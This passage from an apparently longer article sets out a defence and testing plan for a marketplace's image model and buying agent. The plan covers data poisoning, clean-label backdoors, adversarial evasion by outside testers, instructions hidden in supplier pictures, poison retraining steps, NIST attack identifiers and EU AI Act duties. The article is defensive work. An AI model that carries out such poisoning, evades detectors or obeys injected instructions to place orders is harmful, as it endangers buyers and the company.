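A CLIP filter alone would almost certainly miss the samples with accurate captions. The company could then add another filter or tighten the limit on new websites. If it accepted only 20 pictures from each site, the attacker could submit 400, and the filters could miss up to a quarter of them. An attacker could still get around the limit by opening many accounts on large photo-sharing sites, which the company exempts.

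This standard is also too lenient for an attack on one particular picture, because Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with only three poisoned samples among three million pairs. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommend controlling access to the data and recording its origin, as well as filtering it.

An attack can survive the removal of most of its samples, as ToxicTextCLIP did, so twice a year the company also spends $8,000 to train a test model with the surviving test samples left in. It gives this model 1,000 new photographs with the patch and compares the answers with those of a clean model, which was trained without any test samples. If the clean model gives the planted false answer 1% of the time, a rate above 3% in the test model counts as a failure. Nobody may use the test model for anything else.

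### Measuring false alarms

Suppose the company is considering a detector for altered uploads. For two weeks, the detector runs on all 280,000 uploads without blocking any, and it flags 1,400. That is only 0.5% of uploads, but checking 100 alarms a day at three minutes each takes five hours.

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and the detector catches 70% of them, about two of the 100 daily alarms are genuine. The reviewer has time for 60 alarms a day, so a rate above 0.3% is a failure. The company can raise the detector's threshold to meet that limit, but it then has to remeasure how many attacks the detector catches.

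The overall false-alarm rate can hide problems for particular customers. For instance, a stateful detector may flag sellers who upload six nearly identical photographs of a sofa. The company should therefore count false alarms separately for repeated uploads, pictures with a lot of text and photographs from old phones. A detector that blocks one in ten sellers with old phones is unacceptable, even if it rarely flags anyone else.

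Any step that alters the pictures also needs a test for lost accuracy. The company runs 1,000 correctly labelled listings through the model with and without that step. It accepts at most ten additional errors overall and none on recalled products, because a child could be injured if the model misses a serial number.

### Attacks by testers who know the defence

The detector might pass these tests and still fail against someone who designs pictures to evade it, so the company also hires outside testers. It gives them its code, its thresholds and the original open model, and lets them see how the system responds to each attempt. They have two weeks to get 100 pictures of banned items onto a private copy of the marketplace. An attempt succeeds only if the listing gets past the model, the detector and the reviewer and goes live.

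The company suspends an account after three rejected listings. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an account gets at least one banned item onto the site is

1 − (1 − p)³

This is 94% at the company's first estimate of 60%, and 27% at 10%. The company counts more than ten successes out of 100 as a failure. That limit is a business decision, and a marketplace for medicines would need a stricter one.

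The testers should also try 100 pictures in which the item is only cropped, blurred or partly covered with a cloth. If these get through as often as the adversarial ones, a better perturbation detector would be of little benefit.

To test the agent, the testers build their own shop, so that no real supplier gets false orders. They may alter any product picture in it. In this test, the company assumes that the testers will fool the model and checks what happens next. The system fails if an order above $50 goes ahead without approval, or if the agent's approval request describes the purchase in its own words instead of copying the seller and price from the checkout page.

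The company needs to repeat all these tests when it changes the base model, the filters or the agent's permissions. A defence that passed earlier tests can also fail against a new attack, as Blacklight did when Liu and colleagues randomised DPAttack.

### Retraining after a poison is found

Under the NSA guidance's rule of thumb, slow deterioration suggests data drift (the gradual change in a system's inputs over time), and an abrupt change suggests an attack. This works badly for a company that releases a new model every month, because any change in the model's behaviour arrives abruptly. A successful backdoor also may not affect ordinary accuracy. The company is more likely to learn of one from a strange pattern in complaints, such as reports that recalled cots get past the model whenever a certain sticker is visible.

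Once it has confirmed such a pattern, it proceeds as follows:

1. It stops using the model to approve the affected items and sends them to a person.
2. It finds training pictures that could have taught the model the pattern. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which works back from an error in the deployed model to the training samples responsible.
3. It uses its records to find every other picture from the same domains, and searches the rest of the data for similar pictures. With two confirmed samples, it can try a method like SAGE.
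4. It removes everything from the suspect sources, including pictures that look harmless, because a few missed samples may be enough to restore the backdoor.
5. It retrains from weights that predate the poison.
6. It tests the new model on at least 1,000 photographs with the trigger. The retraining has failed if the false answer is clearly more common than in a model that never received the suspect data.
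7. It checks the listings that the poisoned model approved.

Going back to last month's model is quicker, but only safe if the records show that the poison arrived later. Training the poisoned model further on clean data is riskier, because Nightshade largely survived that in tests by Shan and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues list other repairs, such as pruning (removing parts of the network), but note that most backdoor defences were made for older image classifiers and triggers that always look the same. A company that can retrain for $8,000 has little reason to depend on these repairs.

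If the backdoor survives retraining, it may come from the open model itself, in which case the company would have to switch to another one. The agencies advise that, before adopting such a model, users ask its developer for assurances that the training data contained no known poison.

### How the plan compares with the agencies' guidance

The NSA guidance is voluntary. It warns that people with few resources could carry out both split-view and frontrunning poisoning. It assigns much of the work to dataset publishers, who should attach hashes, periodically download their own lists again and investigate any changes. Those who collect snapshots should randomise the order or leave time for review. The company can't take these steps for a publisher, but it can prefer an index whose publisher takes them.

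Pages that a crawler collects directly have no earlier trusted version. The agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker has to control many of them. The company's index consists largely of photographs of individual pieces of furniture, most of which appear on only one site, so this rule would remove most of its data. The agencies advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

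The guidance is less reliable on two points. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, provided there are few of them. That may help against an attack on a common word, but it may do little against a backdoor. The agencies also give 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which overstates the threat.

The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and ask developers for evidence, such as test results, that their methods work. They don't prescribe a filter, and they let each organisation decide what miss rate is acceptable and how many false alarms it can tolerate.

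### Describing the attacks in NIST's terms

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each category has an identifier, which helps a company compare its tests with those of a supplier or auditor. The company's main threats correspond to these categories:

| Threat to the company | NIST category | Identifier |
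|---|---|---|
| Training pictures that corrupt a common word | Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 |
| Pictures with a trigger and false captions | Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 |
| Pictures with a trigger and accurate captions | Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 |
| Training pictures that make the model misread one item | Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 |
| An altered upload, made without the company's weights | Black-box evasion | NISTAML.025 |
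| Instructions to the agent hidden in a supplier's picture | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 |

The categories describe what an attack does, so the company still needs its own list of the routes by which images arrive. Someone who controls a lapsed domain, for example, could attempt any of the four kinds of poisoning in the table. Evasion appears only in the index for predictive systems, although the company uses a generative model to make the same kind of decision. NIST has announced an error on the page with most of the identifiers, so the company should check for corrections before copying identifiers into a contract.

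The taxonomy is voluntary. It describes defences and their weaknesses but by design sets no acceptable level of risk, so the company can't use it to decide whether ten successful attacks out of 100 is too many.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Articles 10 and 15(5) of the EU AI Act are binding, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

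A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The amended article doesn't specify whether monthly fine-tuning counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A model that describes furniture would probably not be high-risk. If the company adapted it to identify people in camera footage, it could become high-risk, in which case the plan would be part of a legal obligation.

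The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and these must cover where the data came from. Datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The company's records and audit would help to meet these duties. But the article doesn't mention poisoning, and a check for wrong labels would miss clean-label samples.

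According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5*, Article 15(5) requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't require hashes, a particular filter or tests by people who know the defence, and it sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

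The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which gives guidance on the original proposal, applies the cybersecurity requirement to the whole AI system, not just the model. On that reading, a spending limit on an agent could count as a security measure even though the model remains easy to fool.

A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, is meant to turn the requirement into organisational and technical specifications. Under an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act.
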